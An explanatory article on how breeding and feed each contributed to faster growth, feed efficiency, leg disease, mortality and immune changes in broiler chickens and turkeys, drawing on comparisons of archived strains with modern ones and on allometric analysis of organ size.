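Feed contributed more to the improvement in efficiency than to the gain in weight, as a share of each. The feed conversion ratio was 0.72 lower for modern birds on modern feed than for old birds on old feed, and better feed accounts for about a third of that difference if the interaction is split equally. These ratios compare birds of the same age, but farmers sell chickens at a target weight. On 2001 feed, the Ross birds reached 1,815 grams in an estimated 32 days, with a feed conversion ratio of 1.47. The Athens birds on 1957 feed would have needed 101 days, at a ratio of 4.42. Each old bird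 would therefore have eaten roughly 8 kilograms of feed, compared with less than 3 for each modern one. The Athens figures are extrapolated, because those birds weighed only 1,430 grams when the experiment ended at 84 days.

### Whether the feed was fair to the old birds

Nutritionists formulate modern feed for modern birds. If it suits the archived strain poorly, those birds will weigh less on it than they would on a feed that suited them, and the 98% share of the gain attributed to genetics, measured on modern feed, will be too high.

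The old birds grew better on the new feed than on the old in both experiments, so the new feed did not stunt them. But it raised their weight by only 7% in 2001, compared with 22% in 1991, so the 2001 feed may have suited them less well. If it had helped them as much as the 1991 feed did, they would have weighed about 658 grams, and the genetic share on new feed would have been 94%. The 74% share measured on old feed doesn't depend on how the old birds grew on new feed, but it may be too low because the modern birds were eating feed that didn't suit them.

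Wasted feed distorts the efficiency figures more than the weights. Unless researchers collect and weigh spilled feed, such as the crumbs that the 1957 birds wasted in Alberta, it counts as eaten and makes the birds look less efficient than they are. The waste doesn't necessarily slow their growth, because a bird with a full feeder can eat more to make up for what it scatters.

Spillage might also explain why the Athens birds on 1957-style mash had a feed conversion ratio of 3.00 at 42 days in the 1991 factorial experiment but 2.34 in the 2001 one, although their weights were similar. The difference of 0.66 is nearly as large as the total improvement between 1957 and 2001. Whatever caused it, feed conversion ratios from one experiment are a poor baseline for birds in another.

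Mussini gave every bird mash, which removed the difference between mash and pellets. The birds came from three modern Ross strains and a cross of New Hampshire and Columbian chickens that the University of Illinois had kept unselected since the 1950s. In one experiment, 96 pens of 20 males received feed with one of four levels of added oil, with the other nutrients kept in proportion to energy. At 35 days, the old birds weighed about the same at every level, because they ate less as the feed became richer. Ross 308 birds ate more of the richer feed and grew heavier. The other two modern strains, which breeders had selected for breast meat, ate less of it and weighed slightly less. By 42 days, the strains no longer differed significantly in how their weight responded to the oil. Whether old and modern birds respond differently to diet can therefore depend on which modern strain the researchers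 choose and when they weigh the birds.

Mussini got a more consistent result by varying amino acids, the building blocks of protein, from 80% to 105% of the recommended level while holding energy constant. All three modern strains grew heavier on the higher levels, but the old birds' weight hardly changed. Mussini suggests that the extra amino acids go into muscle, which modern birds have much more of. In a separate growth trial, breast meat made up 15% of an old bird's weight at 56 days and 27% to 31% of a modern bird's.

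The old-strain birds digested 87% of the protein and 79% of the energy in the feed, and none of the modern strains differed significantly from them. They grew more slowly mainly because they ate less and built less muscle, not because they digested the feed poorly. This suggests that their small response to modern feed was a real difference between the strains rather than an error in the experiment.

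The interaction between strain and diet is clearer in some measures than in others, though. *Selection for Growth Performance in Broiler Chickens Associates with Less Diet Flexibility* compared four present-day breeds, with growth rates from 30 to 60 grams a day, on a commercial diet and a poorer one meant to resemble what scavenging chickens eat. Birds ate more of the scavenger diet and converted it into weight less efficiently, but neither effect varied significantly with a breed's growth rate.

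The choice of old strain can change the total gain more than any of these details of feeding. At 42 days, the Illinois birds in the oil experiment averaged 1,163 grams, about twice as much as the Athens birds on 2001 feed. The Ross 308 broilers beside them weighed 2,639 grams, a gap of about 1,480 grams between old and modern birds, compared with 2,094 in the 2001 experiment. The Illinois line also may not closely match a 1950s broiler. Mussini cites a similar cross that weighed 1,082 grams at 56 days in 1955, while the Illinois males in the growth trial weighed 2,096. Modern feed never came close to doubling the weight of the Athens birds, so the Illinois line either differs genetically from the 1955 cross or benefited from other changes in husbandry.

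Researchers still use birds of this kind as a baseline. In *Comparative growth, body composition, and allometric development*, Flores Granados (2025) raised 1,760 males at Auburn University and found that two modern strains reached 2 to 3 kilograms in half the time that an unselected New Hampshire and Columbian line needed. All the birds had the same management, so the comparison gives *b* + *i* under modern conditions but can't separate the two.

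### Modern birds on the feed of 1983

An experiment can also keep the strain the same and vary the year of the feeding recommendations. Monteiro and colleagues, at the Federal University of Viçosa in Brazil, published one in December 2025. They raised 1,600 Cobb 500 broilers, half of them male, in 80 pens for 42 days. Each pen followed one of four feeding programmes. Three came from the 1983, 2017 and 2024 editions of the Brazilian feeding tables, and the fourth was the breeding company Cobb's 2022 recommendation.

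The programmes differed in nutrients, in how many times the feed changed as the birds grew, and in whether males and females received different feed. These are the results, averaged over the sexes:

| Programme | Feeding phases | Separate feed for each sex | Weight gain | Feed eaten | Feed conversion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian tables, 1983 | 2 | No | 2.95 kg | 6.16 kg | 2.10 |
| Brazilian tables, 2017 | 4 | Yes | 3.28 kg | 5.56 kg | 1.69 |
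| Cobb, 2022 | 4 | No | 3.04 kg | 5.09 kg | 1.68 |
| Brazilian tables, 2024 | 5 | Yes | 3.17 kg | 4.89 kg | 1.54 |

Birds on the 2024 programme gained 7% more weight than those on the 1983 one and ate 21% less. Their feed conversion ratio was 26% lower, so newer feed improved efficiency more than weight. In the 2001 experiment, newer feed improved modern birds' weight more than their efficiency, raising their weight by 26% and lowering their feed conversion ratio by 16%. The 2017 programme produced the heaviest birds, but the 2024 programme earned the most after feed costs, at $1.07 per male compared with $0.52 on the 1983 programme.

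Monteiro and colleagues think that amino acids explain much of the difference. The 1983 feed had about as much energy as the 2024 feed but less lysine, which a bird needs to build muscle. As the birds aged, lysine fell from 1.01% to 0.91% of the 1983 feed and, for males, from 1.37% to 1.17% of the 2024 feed. When energy is plentiful and lysine is short, more of the feed turns into fat. At 42 days, the birds on the 1983 programme carried 278 grams of fat and those on the 2024 programme carried 241. Those on the 2017 programme carried even more, 304 grams, although their feed was rich in lysine, so a shortage of lysine can't be the whole explanation.

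The old and new feeds differed in fewer ways in the Viçosa experiment than in the experiments with the Athens birds. All the Viçosa birds ate mash with equivalent amounts of vitamins and trace minerals, so the result is easier to trace to protein, energy and the timing of the phases. This may also be one reason why new feed raised growth by only 7%, compared with the 26% it added to the weight of the 2001 broilers. The earlier experiment also started from an older feed, so pellets and vitamins alone can't explain the difference.

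The Viçosa experiment had no old strain, so it measures only the sum *h* + *i*, the full effect of newer feed on a modern bird. If broilers of 1983 would also have grown 7% more on the 2024 programme, the benefit of newer feed depended little on the change in genes. If they would have grown no more, the whole 7% is interaction. Monteiro and colleagues set out to test whether modern broilers needed better feeding to reach their genetic potential. Their results show that modern birds do worse on old feed, but not whether old birds would have done worse on it too. The experiment also can't show that feed accounts for 7% of the growth gained since 1983, because it doesn't measure that total.

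A comparison with the 2001 experiment suggests that selection has continued to speed up growth since then. The Cobb birds gained 2.95 kilograms in 42 days on the 1983 programme, while the Ross birds of 2001 weighed 2.67 kilograms at that age on 2001 feed. This is only rough evidence, because the birds came from different breeding companies and lived in different countries.

The Edmonton flock founded from 1978 commercial stocks is close in date to the 1983 feed. Raising those birds beside modern ones on the 1983 and 2024 programmes would supply the two missing weights.

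## Leg disease, death and immunity in old and modern poultry

In the 1991 experiment, Havenstein and colleagues measured harms as well as growth. They recorded deaths and their causes every day, and at 42 days they checked the birds' legs for tibial dyschondroplasia. They used a Lixiscope, a low-intensity X-ray viewer that shows the plug of cartilage in a live bird's leg. These percentages of birds had the disease:

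| | 1957 feed | 1991 feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 strain | about 1.2% | about 1.2% |
| 1991 strain | 25.6% | 48.6% |

### Dividing the leg disease between genes and feed

The disease rate was 47.4 percentage points higher in modern birds on modern feed than in old birds on old feed. New genes alone account for 24.4 of those points, new feed alone for none and the interaction between them for 23, according to the same formula used to divide the gain in weight. The interaction accounts for almost half of the rise in disease but only about 15% of the gain in weight in the same experiment.

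On the 1991 feed, the leg disease was forty times as common in the modern strain as in the old one. Feeding modern birds the 1957 diet eliminated nearly half of the disease, but the 1991 feed did no visible harm to the old strain. The effect of the genes therefore depended on the feed, and the modern genes did about twice as much harm on the 1991 feed as on the 1957 feed. This means the share of the rise caused by breeding depends on the order of the changes. It is 51% if the genes changed first and 100% if the feed changed first.

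The old strain's rate of disease is so low that a small effect of feed could go undetected. The 1991 feed multiplied the disease by 1.9 in modern birds. If it did the same in old birds, their rate would rise from 1.2% to 2.3%, and an experiment would need more than 2,000 old birds on each feed to detect that difference reliably. The feed may therefore have the same proportional effect in both strains. Whether it does hardly matters to a farmer, because changing the feed would spare about 1 in 100 old birds but 23 in 100 modern ones.

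### Why richer feed might harm only modern legs

A leg bone lengthens at its growth plate, a layer of cartilage near the end of the bone. Blood vessels grow into the cartilage, minerals harden it, and bone replaces it. Riber and Wurtz (2024), in *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers*, attribute dyschondroplasia to a poor blood supply and too little mineral in this layer. Faster growth leaves more cartilage to convert in the same time, so richer feed could cause the disease by speeding up growth. The old birds also grew about a fifth heavier on the 1991 feed but still weighed less than a third as much as modern birds, so their bones may never have grown fast enough for this conversion to fail.

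Shim and colleagues, whose work Riber and Wurtz review, found evidence for this within a single random-bred broiler population. The fastest-growing quarter, which gained 45 grams a day, had significantly more dyschondroplasia than the slowest-growing quarter, which gained 33 grams.

Growth isn't the only genetic influence, though. Kestin and colleagues found significant differences in dyschondroplasia among four commercial crosses that grew at almost the same rate. Breeders can also change how common the disease is by selecting on it directly. *Twenty-five years of selection for improved leg health in purebred broiler lines* (Kapell, Hill and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which some broilers were selected for more dyschondroplasia and others for less. The disease eventually affected 98% of the high line and 5% of the low line, compared with 30% of a control line.

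Modern birds may also handle minerals differently. Arango (2021), in *Effects of Genetic Selection for Growth Performance on Broiler Calcium and Phosphorus*, compared male Athens birds with modern Cobb 500 males from late incubation to 13 days after hatching. Vitamin D helps a bird absorb the calcium and phosphorus that harden its bones. In the Cobb birds, genes that help activate the vitamin and regulate the two minerals were less active. Arango suggests that this contributes to leg disorders, which would help explain why the mineral content of feed matters more for fast-growing birds. The thesis measured gene activity and bone mineral in young chicks but did not count how many birds later went lame.

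### What this means for remedies

Putting the 1991 birds back on the 1957 feed would roughly halve their dyschondroplasia, but a quarter of them would still have the disease and they would weigh about 17% less at 42 days. Giving the 1991 feed to birds with 1957 genes would avoid nearly all of the disease, but those birds would weigh less than a third as much as the 1991 birds. Neither option is attractive to farmers, and they don't need either if the harmful part of the change since 1957 can be separated from the rest.

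The experiment doesn't identify which change in the feed mattered, because energy, protein, minerals, drugs and pelleting all changed together. Canadian Poultry's *Broilers in the New Millennium* reports that dyschondroplasia was the main cause of a rise in lameness in the 1980s, and that mineral nutrition and lighting affected how often it occurred. Farmers changed their management as a result. Several experiments that Riber and Wurtz review also improved legs by slowing growth without changing the breed. In one, Cobb 700 broilers walked better when researchers restricted their feed so that they gained 48 grams a day rather than 66. In another, a low-energy diet reduced twisting of the legs.

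Breeders can select against the disease while still selecting for growth, because some of its genetic causes are separate from growth. Researchers need to test any remedy on modern birds. A trial of safer feed in the Athens strain would show almost no benefit, because those birds have almost no disease to prevent.

Preventing dyschondroplasia won't necessarily prevent an equal amount of lameness. Riber and Wurtz note that its effect on walking may depend on its severity. *In pursuit of a better broiler*, a trial of bone strength in conventional and slower-growing strains, reported that irregular cartilage filled less than a third of the growth plate in affected birds, and the researchers thought it probably didn't impair their walking. The 48.6% in the 1991 experiment is therefore not a rate of lameness. Havenstein and colleagues did find the disease more common and more severe on the 1991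 feed.

### Deaths from hearts and lungs

By 42 days in the 1991 experiment, 9.1% of the modern birds had died, compared with 3.3% of the old strain. Most of the old strain's deaths came in the first three weeks. Modern birds died throughout the experiment, but mostly after three weeks, from flip-overs and ascites, so a shorter experiment would have missed much of the difference.

In a flip-over, also called sudden death syndrome, the heart of an apparently healthy bird fails and the bird dies within a minute or so, often on its back. In ascites, high blood pressure in the lungs strains the heart until fluid collects in the belly. *Rapid growth problems* (1998) traces deaths from these conditions to selection for more muscle relative to bone, together with feed that supplies every nutrient and encourages high energy intake. That explanation involves both breeding and feed, as with dyschondroplasia,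 but one death rate for each strain isn't enough to work out how many deaths came from each cause.

In the 1991 experiment, mortality in the modern strain was 2.8 times that in the old one. *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* found it only about twice as high. Breeders may have made broilers hardier in the intervening decade, but the modern birds also came from a different breeding company, and a ratio based on few deaths is imprecise.

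A decade later, researchers at the University of Georgia raised Athens birds beside the Cobb 500. Collins, Kiepper and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of 1950s to the 2012 High Yielding Broiler*, report that 4.1% of the Cobb birds had died by six weeks and 9.3% by ten weeks. None of the Athens birds died, but if there had been 300 of them, their true death rate could still have been as high as 1%. Farmers slaughter broilers like the Cobb at about six weeks, so more than half of the Cobb deaths came at ages that few commercial birds reach. The ten-week figure measures deaths among modern birds that are kept past slaughter age and allowed to eat freely, so it overstates what farmers lose.

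Collins and colleagues also weighed the birds' organs and muscles. Breast muscle made up 25% of a Cobb's body weight, compared with 12.5% of an Athens bird's. The Cobb's lungs made up a smaller share of its weight, 0.6% compared with 0.9%, and so did its heart. At six weeks, Cobb males weighed 4.8 times as much as Athens males, so their lungs were only about three times as heavy. This fits the explanation that a modern bird's muscles need more oxygen than its heart and lungs can safely supply. But organs' shares of body weight also change as a bird grows, so part of the difference may come from comparing small birds with large ones.

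The comparison, later published as *Growth, livability, feed consumption, and carcass composition* (2014), had no group on 1950s feed, so it can't show how many of the Cobb deaths a poorer diet would have prevented.

### Immune responses in chickens and turkeys

Selection for growth could also weaken a bird's defences against infection, if it leaves the body fewer resources for them. Qureshi and Havenstein (1994), in *A comparison of the immune performance of a 1991 commercial broiler*, tested this with the strains and feeds of the 1991 experiment. Cheema, Qureshi and Havenstein (2003), in *A comparison of the immune response of a 2001 commercial broiler*, did the same with the 2001 strain.

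Both teams measured the antibodies that birds made against sheep red blood cells, which are foreign to a chicken but can't infect it. Antibodies are proteins that bind to one particular target. A bird first makes a type called IgM, then more of a type called IgG. They also studied macrophages, cells that gather where tissue is inflamed and engulf foreign material. Qureshi and Havenstein measured natural killer cells, which can destroy infected cells without earlier exposure to the infection. Cheema and colleagues injected a plant protein into the web between the toes. The protein makes immune cells called T cells multiply, and the resulting swelling roughly measures their response.

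*A comparison of the immune response of 2003 commercial turkeys* (2007) applied the design to a second species. The old birds came from RBC2, a randombred control strain from 1966. The modern birds came in equal parts from three commercial strains, Nicholas, British United Turkeys of America and Hybrid, so the result doesn't depend on one company's stock. Some birds of each strain ate feed typical of 1966, and others ate feed typical of 2003. The researchers also injected carbon particles into the birds' blood and measured how quickly scavenging cells removed them.

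The table gives the results for modern birds relative to the old strain:

| Measure | 1991 broilers | 2001 broilers | 2003 turkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibodies to sheep cells | Lower | Lower for much of the trial | Same in total; IgG lower on one test |
| Toe-web swelling | – | Greater | No significant difference |
| Macrophages or other cells at inflamed sites | Similar | More | – |
| Ability to engulf foreign material | Similar | Same share of macrophages active, but each engulfed more | Faster removal of carbon |
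| Natural killer cells | Active in more birds | – | – |
| Immune organs relative to body weight | – | Smaller, except the thymus | Bursa larger |

Modern chickens consistently did worse than the old strain only at making antibodies. Their macrophages worked as well or better, and more of the 1991 birds had active natural killer cells. Cheema and colleagues concluded that selection had reduced the "adaptive arm" of immunity, the part that learns to recognise particular targets. But that arm also includes T cells, and the modern birds had a stronger toe-web response, which depends on T cells. The evidence therefore suggests that modern birds produce less antibody and have perhaps shifted towards other defences, not that their immune system is weaker overall.

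Feed may also have contributed to the antibody result. In the 1991 experiment, old-strain males on the 1957 diet had the most antibodies. If the old strain produced fewer antibodies on modern feed, the loss attributed to genes would be smaller under modern conditions. In the 2001 experiment, the interactions of strain, diet and sex followed no consistent pattern, so they don't establish whether feed contributed.

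Neither team infected the birds, so the lower antibody levels don't show how much more often modern birds would fall ill on a farm. Havenstein and colleagues reported that older modern birds died mainly from failures of the heart and circulation rather than infections. But a research station may expose birds to fewer diseases than a commercial house does, so weaker antibody production could matter more in a commercial house.

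Both chicken experiments also used the Athens strain as their baseline. If its founders happened to produce many antibodies, or if genetic drift later raised the strain's response, both experiments would show a loss that breeders didn't cause. The choice of modern strain can also change the result. *The influence of genetic background versus commercial breeding programs on chicken immunocompetence* compared Ross 308 and Cobb 500 broilers with three indigenous chicken populations. Antibody responses varied among the populations, but not consistently between commercial and indigenous birds, and the Cobb birds resembled the indigenous chickens more than the Ross birds. None of the indigenous populations was an archived ancestor of the broilers, so the study can't measure what selection changed.

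Total antibodies and IgM didn't differ between the old and modern turkey strains. The old strain had more IgG seven days after a second dose of sheep cells, but the modern birds removed carbon faster. Relative to body weight, the modern birds also had a larger bursa, the organ where a bird's antibody-producing cells mature. The researchers concluded that selection had not harmed most of the immune indicators they measured. They tested only young birds, so they could have missed a weakness that develops after sexual maturity.

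A second turkey study, Bender's *The Importance of Genetics*, seems to contradict this result. It compared traditional varieties with a commercial strain on outdoor range and found lower mortality and better immune responses in the traditional birds. But traditional varieties are separate breeds that people have selected for other traits, and they may also suit outdoor conditions better than a strain bred for indoor production. The 1966 control strain is therefore a better baseline for the effects of commercial selection, though Bender's comparison is more useful to a farmer choosing a turkey to raise on pasture.

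Selection for growth may still have harmed modern turkeys' legs. Peter Ferket, who worked on both broiler feeding experiments, told an audience that selection for larger breasts had shifted turkeys' weight forward and made them stand and walk on their toes, which he said had increased leg problems in some birds, according to Canadian Poultry. This is an expert's explanation rather than a measured difference from the 1966 strain, so it doesn't establish how much leg disease selection caused.

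### Leg health since breeders selected against disease

The modern birds in the dyschondroplasia experiment hatched more than thirty years ago, and breeding companies have selected against leg defects since then. Aviagen, the company that breeds the Ross 308, increased its efforts after Mercer and Hill published a genetic analysis of three of its lines in 1984. They had predicted that programmes selecting for weight would at best keep leg defects at their existing level.

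Kapell and colleagues followed the same three lines from the mid-1980s to 2010. Five of the six authors worked for Aviagen, and the sixth, Hill, was at the University of Edinburgh. Trained staff examined 1 million to 2.3 million birds in each line, and the company did not breed from any bird with a leg deformity, crooked toes or dyschondroplasia. The share of birds with deformed long bones fell by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points a year, and the share with dyschondroplasia fell by 0.4 to 1.2 points a year from 1990. Over the same period, weight at selection rose by 34 to 39 grams a year. In the last three years, 4.6% to 8% of the males examined had dyschondroplasia.

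That is far below the 48.6% of the 1991 experiment, but the two figures describe different groups of birds. Aviagen normally checked for dyschondroplasia only in males it was considering as parents, after rejecting birds with visible leg defects. Kapell and colleagues acknowledge that the rate may be higher among the birds it did not check. The birds were also purebred, whereas farmers raise crosses of several lines.

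Kapell and colleagues didn't correct the trends for changes in husbandry or measurement, so they also reflect those changes. Dyschondroplasia increased in 2007, when the company bought a more accurate X-ray viewer. Bone deformities peaked around 2003, when the company reduced the phosphorus in the feed and changed how staff recorded defects.

Kapell and colleagues cite a 2007 comparison by Fleming, Fisher and McAdam of three modern broiler lines with unselected control lines from 1972. The modern lines were heavier, converted feed more efficiently and generally had a higher percentage of birds with good legs. Mortality didn't differ significantly. McAdam also worked for Aviagen, so this isn't independent evidence, but a comparison with control lines is a stronger design than a trend over time. The result suggests that selection can reverse some of the harm that earlier selection caused. It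 doesn't show that modern birds' legs are as sound as those of 1950s birds, because the 1972 birds may already have had more leg disease than their predecessors.

*Limb Health in Broiler Breeding* (Siegel, Barger and Siewerdt, 2019) estimated the genetic part of the trend at a second breeding company, Cobb-Vantress, which employed two of the three authors. It used BLUP to separate genetic change from changes in conditions, with data on about 1.4 to 1.5 million birds in each of three lines. Over 11 to 14 years, the genetic tendency to dyschondroplasia fell in all three lines, although in one it levelled off after an early improvement. Three kinds of leg deformity also declined. Fourteen years is about 17 generations at Cobb's pace, long enough for Hill's warning about accumulated errors in such estimates to apply.

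Researchers outside the companies agree that dyschondroplasia has become less common. Riber and Wurtz, of Aarhus University and the US Department of Agriculture, attribute the decline to selection. *In pursuit of a better broiler* found the disease mainly in the faster of the slower-growing strains and not in conventional broilers. It suggests that companies had selected harder against leg defects in their conventional birds. The researchers killed lame birds promptly, however, so they may have missed some cases. *Providing organic macro minerals and an elevated platform improved tibia characteristics* found dyschondroplasia in fewer than 1% of either fast- or slower-growing birds at 2.3 kilograms, although the fast-growing birds' legs were more crooked.

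If the 1991 experiment were repeated today, the interaction between genes and feed might be much smaller, because a modern bird with a low risk of dyschondroplasia would gain less from a safer diet, just as the 1957 birds did.

Walking has not improved as clearly. Knowles, Kestin and colleagues (2008) surveyed commercial flocks in Britain for *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*. According to the University of Bristol's *Welfare concerns for broiler chickens*, they assessed 51,000 birds in 176 flocks at an average age of 40 days. More than 27% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk, even though farmers were already culling severely lame birds. The main risk factors were associated with rapid growth.

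Slaughterhouse figures look much more favourable. Kapell and colleagues report that Canadian inspectors condemned 4.8 of every 10,000 broilers for twisted legs in 1999 and only 0.2 in 2007. However, inspectors reject few carcasses for leg defects, and the 3.3% of British birds that could hardly walk equals 330 in every 10,000. A fall in condemnations is therefore weak evidence that fewer birds reach slaughter with a painful or awkward gait.

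Modern breeds differ in lameness even when researchers raise them in similar conditions. Dixon, whose work Riber and Wurtz review, found obvious lameness in 27% to 39% of birds from three fast-growing breeds and in 10% of birds from a slower-growing one. In Danish surveys, birds in both conventional and organic flocks walked substantially worse in 2022 than in 2016–17. By 2022, organic farms had switched breeds and could let their birds grow slightly faster, which may explain the decline in organic flocks.

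*Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, another Danish study, found leg disorders in more than 10% of the birds that died or that farmers killed, with no significant difference among types of production. The risk to living birds could still have differed, because if a fast-growing flock loses more of its birds overall, the same percentage of deaths represents more birds with leg disorders.

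Some recent genetic progress may not yet have reached farms. *Managing health issues in broilers* (2026) estimates that a company's selection decision takes about four years to affect commercial flocks. But even successful selection against dyschondroplasia would not prevent every kind of lameness. Kestin and colleagues found that the two commercial crosses with the most dyschondroplasia had the straightest legs, so breeders can't use one leg disease to measure the others.

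A bacterial infection of the bones, formerly called femoral head necrosis, is also a major cause of poor walking. Fast growth can open tiny cracks in the bone and cartilage, where bacteria settle. Siegel and colleagues found little genetic improvement in this condition, although it was the most heritable of the five leg traits they studied. Cobb had included it in selection for only part of the period. Staff also have to kill a bird to inspect the top of its thigh bone, so the company must judge potential parents by their siblings' bones.

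## Using strains of several dates and comparing bodies of different sizes

Most of the poultry experiments compared one old strain with one modern strain at the same age. They can show that breeding changed a trait but not when. For example, the comparison of Aviagen's birds with control lines from 1972 could not show whether legs had already worsened by 1972. Matching birds by age also means comparing small birds with much larger ones, so if the heart or lungs make up a smaller share of the modern bird's weight, the difference may reflect only body size.

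Researchers at the University of Alberta addressed both problems. They raised their 1957 and 1978 strains beside a 2005 Ross 308 broiler, with 180 chicks of each strain in four pens. All the birds ate one modern diet, designed for the Ross, for 56 days, so the differences between strains include any interaction between genes and modern feed. From 21 days on, they killed eight birds of each strain twice a week and weighed their muscles and organs.

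### Dating a change

| | 1957 strain | 1978 strain | 2005 broiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at 42 days | 586 g | 1,205 g | about 2,780 g |
| Feed conversion ratio to 42 days | 2.88 | 1.90 | 1.67 |
| Feed eaten per gram of breast meat, 22 to 56 days | 28.2 g | 17.0 g | 9.4 g |

Growth improved fairly steadily. Weight at 42 days rose by about 3.5% a year between the first two strains and 3.1% a year between the last two. The feed conversion ratio fell much less evenly, with about four fifths of the improvement coming before 1978. Some of that early improvement is only apparent, because the 1957 birds scattered so much of their feed.

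The researchers also calculated residual feed intake, the energy a bird eats beyond what its weight and growth would predict. The 1957 birds ate 14 kilocalories a day more than predicted. The 1978 birds ate 7 less than predicted and the 2005 birds 2 less, but these two strains did not differ significantly. The fall in the feed conversion ratio between 1978 and 2005 therefore probably came from faster growth, which meant that a smaller share of the feed went to keeping the bird alive.

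Breast muscle changed later than growth did. Breeders had doubled the bird's growth by 1978, but at a given body weight the large breast muscle was no heavier in the 1978 strain than in the 1957 strain. It was much heavier in the 2005 broiler. This timing fits the market's shift from whole birds to parts and processed products. American companies sold 83% of broilers whole in 1962 and only 11% in 2005.

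In the 1991 experiment, the large breast muscle made up a 25% larger share of the body at 43 days in 1991 males than in males of the 1957 strain. The Alberta researchers found a difference of 79% for 2005 males. Much of the change may therefore have come after 1991, although the two modern birds came from different breeding companies.

At a given weight, the 1978 birds had more abdominal fat than the 1957 birds, and the 2005 birds had an amount in between. An experiment with only the oldest and newest strains would have shown a modest increase and missed the reversal. Selection for efficiency could explain the later fall, because a bird uses more than twice as much energy to put on a gram of fat as a gram of protein. The evidence for the fall is borderline, with a p-value of 0.05.

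A series of strains can place a change between two dates, but only if each strain is typical of its time. The 1978 birds came from a dam line, which supplies the mothers of commercial broilers. If companies were already selecting for breast meat in the sire lines, the 1978 strain would make that change look later than it was. Both old strains also weighed somewhat less than their ancestors were recorded to weigh, so the dates are reliable only if neither strain has drifted much.

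### Separating an organ's change from the body's size

At 56 days, the gut made up 9.0% of body weight in the 1957 strain and 5.2% in the 2005 broiler. This difference may be due to the broiler's larger body rather than to breeding that shrank the gut. Tickle, Paxton and colleagues (2014), in *Anatomical and biomechanical traits of broiler chickens across ontogeny*, found that the heart, lungs and intestines all shrink as a share of the body while a single modern broiler strain grows from hatching to slaughter. A 1957 bird would probably show the same trend if it grew large enough.

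Biologists describe this kind of relationship with an allometric curve:

y = ax^b

Here y is the weight of the organ and x is the weight of the body. The exponent b is unrelated to the *b* that stood for the effect of new genes. If b is 1, the organ keeps a constant share of the body. If b is below 1, its share shrinks as the animal grows, and if b is above 1, it increases. The coefficient a sets the height of the curve.

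The Alberta researchers used eviscerated weight, the weight of the bird without its internal organs, for x. For the hearts of 1957 males, they estimated a at 0.0379 and b at 0.705. A male with an eviscerated weight of 600 grams should then have a heart of:

0.0379 × 600^0.705 = 3.4 grams

When body weight doubles, heart weight increases by a factor of 2^0.705, or 1.63, so the heart's share of body weight falls by 18%. If the body is five times as heavy, the heart is only 3.1 times as heavy and its share is 38% lower. A modern bird could therefore have a much smaller heart for its weight than a 1957 bird of the same age, even if both followed the same curve relating heart weight to body weight.

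To test whether two strains follow the same curve, the researchers fitted one curve to each strain and added up the squared distances between the birds and their curves. They then fitted a single curve to all the birds and did the same. The single curve always fits worse, and the question is whether it fits worse by more than chance would produce:

F = [(SS₁ − SS₂) / (df₁ − df₂)] ÷ (SS₂ / df₂)

SS₁ is the sum of squares for the single curve and SS₂ the sum for the separate curves. Each df is the number of birds minus the number of coefficients fitted. A large F means the strains' curves differ, so the organ has changed in a way that body size can't explain. The test uses every bird the researchers dissected, so they don't need a large sample at each age.

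The next table gives the weights the fitted curves predict for males with an eviscerated weight of 600 grams, and the results of the tests on whole curves.

| | 1957 | 1978 | 2005 | Change in the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large breast muscle | 49 g | 46 g | 61 g | Up after 1978 |
| Small breast muscle | 16 g | 14 g | 14 g | Down by 1978; no difference remained by 2005 |
| Drumsticks | 54 g | 51 g | 47 g | Lower in 2005 than in either old strain |
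| Liver | 12 g | 13 g | 18 g | Up by 1978 and again by 2005 |
| Gut | 56 g | 57 g | 60 g | No significant change from 1957 to 2005 |
| Heart | 3.4 g | 3.9 g | 4.1 g | Up by 1978; 2005 not significantly different from 1957 |

The gut's share is much lower in the modern bird at 56 days because the modern bird is larger, so the difference is not evidence that breeders shrank the gut. The breast did change, since the modern male's large breast muscle is about 25% heavier at equal weight. The difference in the muscle's share at the same age is much greater, at 79%, partly because the modern bird is larger and the breast grows faster than the rest of the body in every strain.

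When two birds weigh the same, the one with more breast must have less of something else, so the lighter drumsticks don't necessarily mean that breeders weakened the legs.

The Alberta test is weaker for comparing the oldest and newest birds because their weights overlapped very little. The Ross broilers already averaged about 830 grams when dissections began at 21 days, and the 1957 birds had reached only 905 grams when dissections ended. The comparison therefore depends mostly on whether one curve can fit both small old birds and large modern ones. If the true relationship bends between those sizes, the test could miss a real change or detect a false one. The 1978 strain overlapped more in weight with both of the others.

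### Disagreement about the heart and liver

In *Comparison of a modern broiler line and a heritage line unselected since the 1950s* (2009), Schmidt, Persia and colleagues raised 120 males of the unselected Illinois cross beside 120 Ross 708 males for five weeks. The body weights of the two lines overlapped over a wider range. Among birds that weighed between 502 and 1,207 grams, hearts averaged 5.3 grams in the modern line and 6.6 grams in the unselected one, so the modern heart was about 20% lighter in birds of similar size. The Alberta researchers, by contrast, found no significant difference between the 1957 and 2005 strains.

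The two experiments also gave different results for the liver. The modern Alberta birds had heavier livers for a given body weight, but Schmidt and colleagues found little difference between lines, except that the modern liver reached its largest share of body weight at one week instead of two. They also found a longer intestine in the modern line. In birds of about 745 grams, the two lower sections of the small intestine were each 55 centimetres long in the Ross birds and 47 in the Illinois birds. This can fit with the unchanged gut weight in Alberta, because a longer intestine is not necessarily heavier.

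The choice of old strain may explain some of the disagreement. The Illinois birds weighed 1,047 grams at 35 days, more than twice as much as Alberta's 1957 strain at that age. But the choice of strain can't easily explain the liver result, because Flores Granados used the same kind of cross in the Auburn experiment and found that the liver, pancreas and intestines grew faster relative to the body in two modern Ross crosses. Those birds lived to at least 56 days, so some differences may have appeared too late for a five-week experiment to detect.

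Other studies give no clear answer on the heart. Sandercock, Nute and Hocking (2009), in *Quantifying the effects of genetic selection and genetic variation for body size*, studied 37 lines and found proportionally smaller hearts in the broilers, but they compared birds at the same ages. *Heart ventricular histology and microvasculature* compared Ross broilers with a dual-purpose line, kept for both eggs and meat. The broilers' hearts made up a smaller share of the body at 35 days, but the difference was not significant at equal body weight. Wall and Anthony (1995), in *Inheritance of carcass variables*, found the opposite of Schmidt's result. They raised broiler breeders and Giant Jungle Fowl until each bird weighed about 1,818 grams, and the jungle fowl had the lighter organs.

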